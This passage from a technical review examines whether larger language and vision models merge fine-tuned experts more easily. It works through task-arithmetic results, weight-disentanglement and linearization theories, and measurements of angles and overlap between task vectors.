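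### What "easier to merge" means here

Wang and colleagues state in their summary for general readers that "larger base models are easier to merge." Their paper defines this to mean that a larger model should have a lower loss for a fixed number of experts, and that it should need fewer experts to come within a chosen distance of its loss floor.

Larger Qwen models clearly meet the first condition, but this may only reflect better base models, as with the benchmark scores. The floor includes the base model's loss, L(θ₀), which is generally lower in larger models, and the individual experts' losses also fell with size.

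The second condition is about merging itself, and the results are mixed. In code, a merge needs eight experts at 0.5 billion parameters and five at 32 billion to come within 0.01 of the floor. In biology, it needs about 18 at both sizes, twice as many as the experiment had.

The first condition is still sensible for a developer to want. The formula helps in deciding whether to pay for a larger base model or for more experts, regardless of how the model stores what it learned. In biology, the fitted loss drops by 0.14 when the number of experts goes from one to nine, and by 0.63 when the nine-expert merge grows from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

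### What the averages hide

Averaging over groups can make merging look harmless to a skill that it badly damages. Wang and colleagues also ran benchmark tests on merges of five Llama experts, and these results include each expert's own score. Using task arithmetic, they found that the 8-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy over all the tests rose from 41.1% with one expert to 46.9% with five. The scores below, in percent, compare the five-expert merge with the best single expert on four of the tests:

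| Test | Best expert, 3B | Merged, 3B | Best expert, 8B | Merged, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.2 | 33.4 | 83.5 | 67.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 35.1 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 41.5 | 30.5 | 54.3 | 42.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 89.1 | 35.6 | 81.6 | 42.8 |

On instruction following, the five 8-billion-parameter experts averaged 25.1% individually, the same as the merged model. A curve of average score against number of experts merged would therefore start and end at the same height, even though the merged model scored less than half as high as the instruction-following expert. In mathematics, the curve would rise from the experts' average of 36.9% to the merged model's 67.9%, which is still almost 16 points below the mathematics expert's score.

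The larger model kept a larger share of the best expert's score on three of the four tests, which gives some support to the claim that size helps. But the tables omit the base models' scores, so readers can't calculate retention from them. The refusal results are discouraging at both sizes, because merging in four other experts roughly halved the refusal rate at 8 billion parameters and cut it by more than half at 3 billion.

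In the Qwen experiments, Wang and colleagues also added experts to DARE merges one at a time, in random orders, and recorded how each addition changed the loss in every domain. At 32 billion parameters, adding the physics expert lowered the biology loss by 0.074 on average. Like the gains on held-out tasks in the PaLM-2 experiments, this improvement is evidence against the idea that larger models store fine-tuned behaviors separately.

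Mathematics experts lowered the loss on science by an average of 0.014 at 7 billion parameters, then raised it by 0.011 at 14 billion and 0.013 at 32 billion. These effects are small. A mathematics expert could hurt science through what it learned, or just by diluting the science experts, because each new expert reduces the weight on those already in the merge. Either way, there is no sign that the effects disappear as the model grows.

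### What a shorter tail would mean

Even if the tail did shrink reliably with size, we couldn't infer separate storage from that. A model with perfectly separate storage would still have a tail. Suppose that the loss on biology depends only on the strength s of the biology task vector, with these invented numbers:

loss = 1 − 0.4s + 0.2s²

The base model, with s = 0, has a loss of 1, and the biology expert, with s = 1, has a loss of 0.8. A random group of k experts out of nine includes the biology expert with probability k/9, and averaging gives it strength 1/k. The average loss over all groups is

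(k/9)(1 − 0.4/k + 0.2/k²) + (1 − k/9) = 0.956 + 0.022/k

The loss in this example has the form of a floor plus a tail, even though no expert interferes with any other. With all nine experts merged, the loss is 0.958, so dilution alone has removed about four fifths of the biology expert's improvement. If a larger base model were already better at biology, so that fine-tuning improved the loss by 0.1 instead of 0.2 along a curve of the same shape, the tail would halve without any change in how the model stores information.

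Smaller updates also shorten the tail. Task arithmetic's tail was about a third shorter than averaging's in the sciences because it multiplied the same experts' changes by 0.8. How large the updates are at each model size depends on how the experts were trained. Wang and colleagues list a single recipe, with one learning rate and two passes through the data, but that recipe may not change small and large models by the same amount.

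The loss from merging can depend heavily on how long the experts were trained. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 experts of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. Longer training made the experts' predictions differ more, and merges by simple averaging lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the end. Merges by TIES, however, did best with experts trained past the point of lowest validation loss. A tail fitted to one training recipe and one merging rule may therefore not carry over to others.

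The tail also gets shorter when experts' updates are more alike, which is nearly the reverse of storing them separately. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, consider experts whose weight changes each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. Averaging k of them leaves a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Only the part of the variance multiplied by 1 − ρ shrinks as experts are added. If ρ is high, little of the variance can average away, so the curve flattens early. In the merging law, what the experts share goes into the mean task vector μ and affects the floor. For task vectors of a given length, the spread Σ is smallest when they all point in the same direction and much larger when they are orthogonal.

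The Qwen experts were likely to be similar because all nine learned from solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, and five of the nine subjects were areas of mathematics. Each expert could lower its loss partly by learning to write like DeepSeek-R1, and merging would preserve that because every expert learned it. A further experiment added seven subjects that were more varied, including Japanese, Korean and medicine, and found the same general curve as the number of experts rose to sixteen. It used only a 3-billion-parameter Llama, so it can't show whether size matters more when the experts have less in common.

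Finally, the loss surface could be flatter in larger models, making H smaller. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) measured the trace of H, the total curvature over all directions, for the pretraining loss of several language models and found that it was smaller in larger models. But the tail depends on curvature in the directions where experts differ, and total curvature could fall without those directions becoming flatter.

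Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to model weights and found that larger models could take bigger changes before their benchmark scores collapsed. But the scores stayed flat and then dropped suddenly only when the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. Likelihood-based measures, which are closer to cross-entropy, changed smoothly. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a general instruction dataset also moved it in a direction where its scores fell sooner than in random directions. Tolerance of random changes is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will tolerate another expert's task vector.

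## Theories of why fine-tuned changes add without clashing

A network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so it is not obvious why adding two experts' weight changes should give a model that can do both tasks. Several theories try to explain why it often does. Most describe a condition under which merging works, and fewer explain why larger models would meet that condition better. Nearly all the experiments behind these theories used image classifiers, so it is uncertain how far the theories apply to large language models.

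### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues turned the idea of confinement into an equation. Suppose there are T tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. A model is weight disentangled for the task vectors τ₁ to τ_T if its output splits into separate terms for every choice of strengths λ₁ to λ_T within some range:

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; λ₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; λ_Tτ_T)

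Each g_t depends only on task t's vector and is zero for every input outside D_t. The term g₀ is the base model's output on inputs outside every task's domain, and is zero elsewhere. If one expert was fine-tuned on satellite photographs and another on handwritten digits, the merged model would respond to a picture of a dog exactly as the base model does.

Each term can be a nonlinear function of its task vector, so doubling a vector need not double its effect. A task vector can also be perfectly disentangled from the others even if it makes the model worse at its own task.

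To measure how far a real model departs from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare a merged model with each expert on that expert's own inputs. Their disentanglement error for two tasks is

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = (share of task 1 inputs where the label from θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ differs from the merged model's) + (the same share for task 2, using θ₀ + λ₂τ₂)

The error runs from 0, when merging changes no labels, to 2, when it changes all of them. In the smallest CLIP model tested, the error was low near the base weights and rose once the strengths went above 1. This fits the common experience that task arithmetic works best with a λ below 1.

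Disentanglement error is a weaker test than the definition of weight disentanglement. It is measured only on inputs from the two tasks, while the definition also requires the merged model to behave like its base on all other inputs. A merged model could therefore show emergent misalignment on those other inputs and still have an error of zero. The error also counts only changed labels, so it misses any shift too small to change the top answer.

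Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the region of low error was wider for larger CLIP models. They show this with heatmaps for one pair of tasks, recognizing textures and recognizing scenes, and give no summary number. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) reports the same trend in image classifiers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found a low-error region in a language model, T5-Base, after fine-tuning it on film reviews and question answering, but they tried only that size.

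Accuracy figures are available for three CLIP models after eight experts were merged into each by task arithmetic. The retention row below is approximate because it uses expert accuracies that Ilharco and colleagues reported for a nearly identical setup.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's accuracy | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Merged model's accuracy | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
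| Normalized performance | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.888 |
| Retention | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights, but ViT-B/16 cuts images into smaller patches and so works with finer detail. Size therefore can't explain why normalized performance rose from 0.765 with ViT-B/32 to 0.800 with ViT-B/16. Retention didn't rise between these two models, but it was higher in ViT-L/14, which has more than three times as many weights. This is better evidence for a size effect than most benchmark comparisons offer, though it comes from a single large model.

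### A two-weight example

A model with two weights is enough to show how confinement differs from orthogonality and from additivity. Suppose each input has two features, f₁ and f₂, and the output is

output = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Inputs from task A have the features (1, 0.3), and inputs from task B have (0.3, 1). Both weights start at zero. Expert A's task vector is (1, 0) and expert B's is (0, 1).

| Change to the weights | Output on task A | Output on task B |
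|---|---|---|
| Expert A, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Expert B, (0, 1) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The task vectors are orthogonal, and their effects add exactly. Each vector changes its own task's output by 1 and the other task's output by 0.3, so adding both changes each output by 1.3. Task vectors can therefore be orthogonal and have additive effects while still affecting each other's tasks.

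The disentanglement error could miss this. If the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above 0.5, each expert answers "yes" on its own task and "no" on the other, and the merged model answers "yes" on both. The merged model gives the same answers as each expert on that expert's own task, so the error is zero.

This model has confined task vectors, but they aren't orthogonal. The vector (1, −0.3) changes task A's output by 0.91 and doesn't change task B's, since 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The matching vector for task B is (−0.3, 1), and the cosine between the two is about −0.55. They aren't orthogonal because, when tasks share features, a change confined to one task has to cancel the effect those features would have on the other.

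### The linear regime

An older explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them. For a small enough task vector τ,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. In this linear regime, the effects of any two task vectors add.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP's experts stay in the linear regime by inserting their task vectors into the right-hand side of this formula. If the approximation held, the linearized experts would be as accurate as the real ones, but they were clearly worse at every size. Dividing the merged accuracies by the normalized ones gives a rough estimate of how accurate the experts were individually. In ViT-B/32, the linearized experts reached about 70% and the real ones 93%. In ViT-L/14, the figures were 84% and 96%, so the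 larger model was closer to linear, but the approximation still didn't hold.

The experimenters also merged the eight experts inside the linearized model, and then trained new experts in linearized form from the start:

| Accuracy after merging eight experts | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts, ordinary model | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary experts, linearized model | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
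| Experts trained in linearized form | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The drop in the second row shows that ordinary merging relies on nonlinear effects, so the linear regime can't be the whole explanation. The third row shows that linearity still helps when the expert models are trained in linearized form, although the benefit was smallest in the largest model. Subtracting a linearized task vector from ViT-L/14 also worked better, lowering accuracy on the unwanted task to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for an ordinary one, with the same accuracy on the control task. However, a linearized model takes two to three times as long to run.

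A theoretical result suggests that wider networks are more linear. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the network's width, so quadrupling the width would halve the error. Their proof covers transformers, the architecture of most language models, and allows fine-tuning to start from a pretrained model. But it assumes a squared-error loss, a learning rate that falls as width grows, and a nonstandard scaling of attention. It is therefore better evidence that the error falls with width than it is for any particular error value in a commercial model.

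Ordinary fine-tuning of language models doesn't always stay in the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep it close to that regime by adding a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the squared distance from the base weights. They prove a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can then differ from its linear approximation. If the penalty is too strong, it can prevent the model from learning the task well.

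Training only some of the weights can have a similar effect. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. The resulting CLIP models were closer to linear than fully fine-tuned ones, and normalized performance after merging rose from 0.77 to 0.87 in ViT-B/32 and from 0.89 to 0.94 in ViT-L/14. In Flan-T5-base, a language model, average accuracy over seven merged tasks rose from 73% to 85%.

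Jin and colleagues infer that experts in the linear regime must be weight disentangled. That doesn't follow. The two-weight model is exactly linear, and its experts still affect each other's tasks. In the linear regime, as *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* points out, confinement needs a further condition:

τ_B · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of task A

To avoid a clash, task B's vector must not change the model's outputs on task A's inputs. Small weight changes make it likely that the effects of the two vectors will add, but something else has to keep task B's vector from affecting those outputs.

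### What pre-training contributes

The ability to combine fine-tuned changes without clashes seems to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their merging experiment with networks that started from random weights. The ViT-B/32 experts averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 4.8% after merging, though its experts had learned little and averaged only 18.0%.

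Merging also failed when experts were trained from random weights in linearized form. These experts averaged 25% to 28% on their own tasks, and the merged models scored between 3.8% and 6.1%. Effects add exactly in a linearized model, so the failure can't be due to networks changing so much from their random starting weights that they leave the linear regime. The task vectors must have been changing outputs on one another's inputs.

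The neural tangent kernel gives a way to look at this spillover. For two inputs x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

and it measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the two-weight model, ∇f is just the list of features, so the kernel between tasks A and B is 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The kernel of task A with itself is 1.09. A gradient step on task A would therefore change task B's output by more than half as much as task A's.

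In pretrained CLIP, the patterns that the linearized model used to classify satellite photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars. In a randomly initialized network, the patterns were poorly concentrated. This is direct evidence that pre-training creates some separation, at least between such different kinds of image. The published measurements cover only one model size, ViT-B/32, so they can't show whether the separation improves with size.

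*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proposes task-feature specialization as a cause. Each column of a weight matrix produces one internal feature, and a model is specialized if no feature affects its output on both task A and task B. In a specialized model, fine-tuning on task B changes only columns that task A doesn't use, so the two tasks can't interfere. The proof assumes the linear regime and assumes that each task vector follows the gradient of its own task. In the two-weight model, the features of 0.3 break the specialization.

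Specialization also underlies the orthogonal weights mentioned earlier, but according to the paper it is rarely complete in practice, because different tasks often share features. The theory therefore explains what would make storage perfectly separate, but it doesn't establish that real models have this property, and it doesn't address model size.

Its experiments, all on CLIP, add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change toward being orthogonal and of length 1. In ViT-L/14, normalized performance (the merged model's accuracy relative to the experts' own) rose from 0.892 to 1.001, which the paper presents as evidence of almost no interference. The merged model's accuracy rose much less, from 84.1% to 88.2%. Dividing these accuracies by the normalized figures suggests that the experts' own accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%. In ViT-B/32, it seems to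 have fallen from about 91% to 78%. The penalty improved the merged models, but much of the rise in normalized performance came from weaker experts.

### Merging as approximate joint training

Another theory doesn't need the tasks to be separate at all. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, start from an expert trained for one epoch, a single pass through its data, by full-batch gradient descent. This method takes one step per epoch, using all the data at once. With learning rate η and task loss L_t, the task vector is exactly

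τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ₀)

Adding the task vectors with strength λ gives

θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_T) = θ₀ − λη(∇L₁(θ₀) + … + ∇L_T(θ₀))

which is what one step of training on all the tasks together would give, with learning rate λη. Merging and joint training are then the same operation.

The merged and jointly trained models diverge after the first step, because each expert computes its next gradient at a different point from the jointly trained model. How much the gradient differs between those points depends on the curvature of the loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between the models is, to leading order, proportional to the square of the learning rate, η², with a coefficient that combines the curvature and the mismatch between the tasks' gradients.

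The experiments used seven image classification tasks. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of the first. Merging experts after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. These results support the theory, but an epoch of ordinary training isn't the single step in the theorem, because it consists of many small steps and often uses an optimizer that rescales the gradient.

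The equivalence holds even if the tasks conflict. If task A's gradient step raises a weight by 1 and task B's lowers it by 1, merging leaves the weight unchanged, and so does a joint training step. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a task vector as a direction toward lower loss on its own task, but this description doesn't cover its effect on other tasks. Fine-tuned models may therefore merge well because their tasks were compatible, even if the behaviors aren't stored separately.

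The theory also doesn't predict that size alone gives an advantage. Zhou and colleagues give an explicit limit on the gap for simple feed-forward networks that doesn't include network width. Larger models would benefit only if they had less curvature or needed smaller steps.

### Rival explanations of easier merging in large models

These theories, together with the benchmark results, leave at least five explanations for why larger models might merge more easily.

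**Compartmentalized storage** would mean that a larger network has more specialized features, so each task vector affects fewer inputs outside its own task. Besides the wider low-error regions in CLIP, the best evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs that Ilharco and colleagues used as a control. Fine-tuning on another task lowered average ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points in ViT-B/32, 10.0 in ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in ViT-L/14. However, about two fifths of this improvement came between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have nearly the same number of weights. Among the language models in MergeBench, larger merged models lost more of their other abilities, not less, although the larger models had been fine-tuned at a higher learning rate.

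**Smaller changes in the linear regime** would make effects add more cleanly without confining them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues favor this explanation of the CLIP trend: with more weights available, each one needs to change less to fit the training examples. The narrowing gap between real and linearized experts and the theorem on width both support this explanation. A smaller change would also reduce ImageNet accuracy less, so the evidence for compartmentalized storage fits this explanation too.

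**Spare capacity** would let a larger network absorb several experts before their changes conflict in the same weights, and **redundancy** would let it make up for weights that merging damages. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the finding that developers can drop more of a task vector's entries in larger models. With redundancy, unlike separate storage, a behavior could have many overlapping copies spread through the network, which would help it survive merging but make it harder to remove.

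**A flatter loss surface** would make a large model tolerant of changes in general, including other experts' task vectors. Larger language models have shown lower curvature and greater tolerance of random changes, which supports this theory. Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism in which lower curvature keeps merging closer to joint training. But low loss on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that behavior outside the benchmark stays the same.

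**When the base model already has the skill**, fine-tuning adds less and merging can lose less. Hazimeh and colleagues provide unusually good data on this because they measured the base model with its main network unchanged, training only a final classification layer for each task. They then compared this baseline with the experts and the merged model. The retention figures in the table are calculated from their averages over eight image tasks.

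| Pre-training and model | Baseline | Experts | Merged | Normalized performance | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k labels, ViT-B | 72.1% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 0.820 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-21k labels, ViT-B | 80.7% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 0.893 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-21k labels, ViT-L | 80.3% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 0.908 | 0.26 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 82.2% | 90.6% | 82.2% | 0.909 | 0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 86.0% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 0.945 | 0.55 |
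| CLIP, ViT-L | 90.8% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 0.967 | 0.36 |

The best merge for the DINO model, which learned from unlabeled images, had λ set to zero, so it used none of the fine-tuned changes, and its normalized performance was 0.909. More pre-training data raised normalized performance from 0.820 to 0.893 in a network of the same size, while retention stayed at 0.09. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L raised normalized performance in both pairs, but retention rose in one and fell in the other.

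The results for the CLIP pair also conflict with the earlier CLIP results, where ViT-L/14 retained more than ViT-B/16. Unlike the baseline here, the earlier one had no classification layer trained for the task. Part of the gain that merging seemed to preserve there may have come from matching images to the right labels, which a new final layer can learn without changing the rest of the network.

Each explanation makes a prediction that could tell it apart from the others:

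| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|
| Compartmentalized storage | When experts gain equally and their task vectors are equally large relative to the base weights, larger models still change less on unrelated inputs. |
| Smaller changes in the linear regime | The advantage disappears if a large model's task vectors are lengthened to match a small model's, relative to the base weights. |
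| Spare capacity and redundancy | Interference stays low up to some number of experts and then climbs, and that number grows with model size. |
| Flatter loss surface | Larger models tolerate random changes better by the same margin as they tolerate other experts' task vectors. |
| Base already has the skill | Retention doesn't rise with size, and the advantage disappears for invented facts that no base model could know. |

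These explanations can all be true, and some of the effects they describe cause others. In the limit that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues derive, the distance a model moves during fine-tuning is proportional to the base model's initial error on the task. A base model that already has most of a skill therefore tends to move less and stay closer to the linear regime. Comparing models of different sizes on familiar benchmarks varies both size and prior knowledge. Teaching each model the same invented facts to the same accuracy would remove the difference in prior knowledge and make any remaining advantage of size easier to interpret.

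## Measured angles and overlap between task vectors

Measuring the angles between task vectors is the easiest way to look for separate storage of behaviors, because it needs only the experts' weights and no test questions. If larger models gave each behavior its own directions, their task vectors might be closer to orthogonal, but this would happen even without separate storage, because random directions also get closer to orthogonal as the number of weights grows.

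### The cosine expected by chance

The cosine of the angle between two task vectors is

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

where ‖τ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is just the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d, positive or negative.

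| Number of weights | Typical cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 |
| 8 billion | 0.00001 |
| 64 billion | 0.000004 |

Going from 1 billion to 64 billion weights cuts the chance level for the cosine between two task vectors to an eighth, regardless of how the model uses the extra weights. At 8 billion weights, a cosine of 0.01 is about 900 times the chance level, so a cosine that looks negligible can still be far from random.

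Real task vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and this raises the chance level if both experts favor the same ones. Suppose fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model always changed the same 1% of its weights. Two unrelated task vectors would then have only 80 million dimensions to differ in, and the chance level would be 0.0001 instead of 0.00001. More generally, if weight i typically changes by sᵢ in both experts, an effective dimension replaces d:

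effective dimension = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

Low-rank updates can have the same problem. For unrestricted changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the chance level is 0.0002. If two rank-16 LoRA adapters share the same matrix A, they can differ only in the 65,536 entries of B, and the chance level rises to about 0.004.

The typical cosine between unrelated task vectors rises above 1/√d only if they share structure. Two sparse vectors with independent nonzero positions still have a typical cosine of 1/√d, because they overlap in fewer places but have larger entries there. The same is true of two adapters with independent random A and B. One way to estimate a realistic chance level is to flip the signs of one task vector's entries at random and recompute the cosine many times. This accounts for the uneven sizes of the entries, but not for a shared low-rank structure.

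### Angles between real experts

The exceptions to orthogonality in the CLIP experiments involve related tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found the largest cosines among three tasks that involve reading digits (handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs) and between two satellite image tasks. They point to earlier work in which adding the task vector for handwritten digits improved accuracy on house numbers. Overlap between task vectors can therefore reflect a shared skill instead of a conflict.

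Task vectors from fine-tuned language models also have small cosines with one another. Hitit and colleagues compared every pair among the twelve public checkpoints for each base model and found that the cosines clustered near zero, some positive and some negative. They also counted the layers in which each pair's changes pointed in similar or opposing directions, and found both kinds even in pairs whose overall cosine was close to zero.

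An overall cosine can obscure strong effects in individual layers, because it is a weighted average of the layers' cosines. If half the layers had a cosine of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average could be zero. Hitit and colleagues take the mix of positive and negative cosines as direct evidence that the experts' changes partly cancel. But two random vectors would also have positive cosines in about half the layers and negative cosines in the rest, so a count of signs is weak evidence without the size of each cosine.

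Near-orthogonality helps explain why averaging these checkpoints was safe. The average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each vector and moves the model a twelfth of the way along each. Hitit and colleagues multiplied this average by values from 0.1 to 1.9 with little effect on accuracy, but multiplying it by 10 caused a large drop. When they added the vectors without dividing by twelve, accuracy fell quickly as the multiplier rose. The averages were safe largely because they barely moved the model, which also means they applied little of each expert's change.

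Reinforcement learning on different subjects can produce changes that are nearly orthogonal to each other. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following, one after another. They isolated the change that reinforcement learning made in each subject and found that no two changes had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value, although that limit is about 360 times the chance level for a model of this size.

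The skills still interfered with each other. The customer service stage cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 23.3% to 6.0% and its score on search questions from 45.2% to 14.6%. The instruction-following stage then brought the search score back up to 33.5%, although that stage included no training on search.

This does not show that orthogonal changes did the damage. The search and customer service stages also included supervised fine-tuning, which the isolated changes seem to leave out. If the complete changes from each stage were orthogonal, the cosines between the cumulative task vectors would multiply. The cosine was 0.22 between the vectors after mathematics and after search, and 0.57 between those after search and after customer service. The cosine between the vectors after mathematics and after customer service would then be about 0.125, but the measured value was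 about 0.08.

Supervised fine-tuning probably also changed the model's predictions more than reinforcement learning did. The comparison used points in the competition mathematics answers where the mathematics checkpoint had been uncertain. Later checkpoints' agreement with its top predictions at those points fell from 73.8% to 67.2% during supervised customer service training, then stayed at 67.2% during the reinforcement learning that followed.

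None of these measurements compares models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so they can't show whether larger models use more separate directions. For example, the checkpoints that Hitit and colleagues collected for the 3-billion-parameter model had different makers and purposes from those for the 8-billion-parameter models. A fair test would fine-tune each size on the same tasks and compare the cosines with a chance level estimated for that size. It would also need pairs of experts trained on the same task, to show how similar their task vectors can be.

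### Orthogonal changes that use the same part of a layer

Two experts can interfere with each other even when the cosine between their task vectors is exactly zero. Suppose expert A changes a weight matrix so that the input pattern v₁ produces an extra output pattern u. Expert B changes the same matrix so that v₂, which is orthogonal to v₁, also produces u. The two changes, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, have a cosine of zero, but both add u to the output, so later layers receive the same extra pattern whichever expert's change produced it.

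Researchers can detect this by comparing subspaces, which are sets of directions, instead of whole vectors. They take the k strongest output directions of each expert's change, U_A and U_B, and compute

overlap = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / k

Here ‖·‖² adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces in a layer of width m have an average overlap of k/m, so greater width alone also lowers this measure. At a width of 4,096, that average is 0.004 for 16 directions and 0.03 for 128.

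*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the overlap between adapters increased with their rank under ordinary training. The proposed explanation is that higher-rank adapters have more freedom to use the base model's dominant directions, which several tasks favor. Some increase would also happen by chance, since larger subspaces share more. Under a different training method, AURA, the overlap stayed almost flat as rank increased. Adapter rank isn't the same as model size, but these results are a reason to doubt that extra capacity automatically leads to separation.

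### How the training recipe changes overlap

The overlap between experts trained on the same tasks can vary widely with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Liu and colleagues varied each separately and measured the experts' "parameter overlap" and the merged model's accuracy. Their main text doesn't define parameter overlap, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

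| Training setting | Parameter overlap | Merged model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.000001 | 85.3% | 79.15% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 72.1% | 80.22% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 58.6% | 81.05% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 45.4% | 81.30% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 31.9% | 80.67% |
| 1 epoch | 42.5% | 80.11% |
| 3 epochs | 46.8% | 81.30% |
| 5 epochs | 44.1% | 81.12% |
| 10 epochs | 38.2% | 80.45% |

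Overlap fell steadily as the learning rate rose, while accuracy peaked and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts trained at low learning rates still use features that the tasks share from pre-training, while higher rates send the experts in separate directions. They think very high overlap causes conflicts, and very low overlap means the experts are too specialized to share useful knowledge.

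Accuracy at the slowest learning rate may simply be low because the experts hadn't learned much. The table gives only the merged model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the experts were weak or the merge was bad. It does show that overlap is a poor guide to accuracy. When the learning rate varied, the best merge had the second-lowest overlap, but when the number of epochs varied, the best merge had the highest overlap. All the accuracies are within about two points of one another.

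Learning rate affects overlap enough to confound comparisons between model sizes. Raising it fivefold, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, cut the overlap from 58.6% to 31.9%. The small and large MergeBench experts differed in learning rate by the same factor, so that difference alone could produce lower overlap in the larger ones.

Less overlap doesn't make a higher learning rate safer for merging, either. When Ilharco and colleagues merged two experts fine-tuned from the largest CLIP model, one for handwritten digits and one for satellite images, higher learning rates reduced the merged model's accuracy faster than the individual experts' accuracy. They recommend more caution with high learning rates when the experts will be merged.

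### Random pruning and redundancy

Pruning offers indirect evidence about how much of a task vector a model needs. Yu and colleagues found that DARE can drop more entries in larger models, which suggests redundancy. But the same trend could arise because the errors from dropping entries average out better in longer sums.

Suppose a unit adds up n inputs xᵢ, and fine-tuning changes its output by Σ τᵢxᵢ. Dropping each entry with probability p and rescaling the rest adds a random error with variance

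(p / (1 − p)) · Σ τᵢ²xᵢ²

If the n terms have about the same size and the same sign, the typical error as a fraction of the change is

√(p / ((1 − p)n))

With 4,096 inputs, the error is about 5% when DARE drops 90% of the entries and 16% when it drops 99%. Quadrupling the width halves both figures. A wider network can therefore lose more entries even if it stores its behaviors the same way as a narrow one. In practice the relative error is larger because the terms partly cancel. But the absolute error shrinks along with the entries of the task vector, so DARE does little harm when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly.

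DARE can do much more harm when the changes are large. Lee, Eo and colleagues (*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, 2026) merged mathematics and code specialists based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The base model averaged 68.0% on six benchmarks, the plain merge scored 49.5%, and a merge that used DARE to drop 90% of each task vector scored 30.0%. DARE divided the surviving entries by 0.1, which made the total change 2.85 times as long as in the plain merge.

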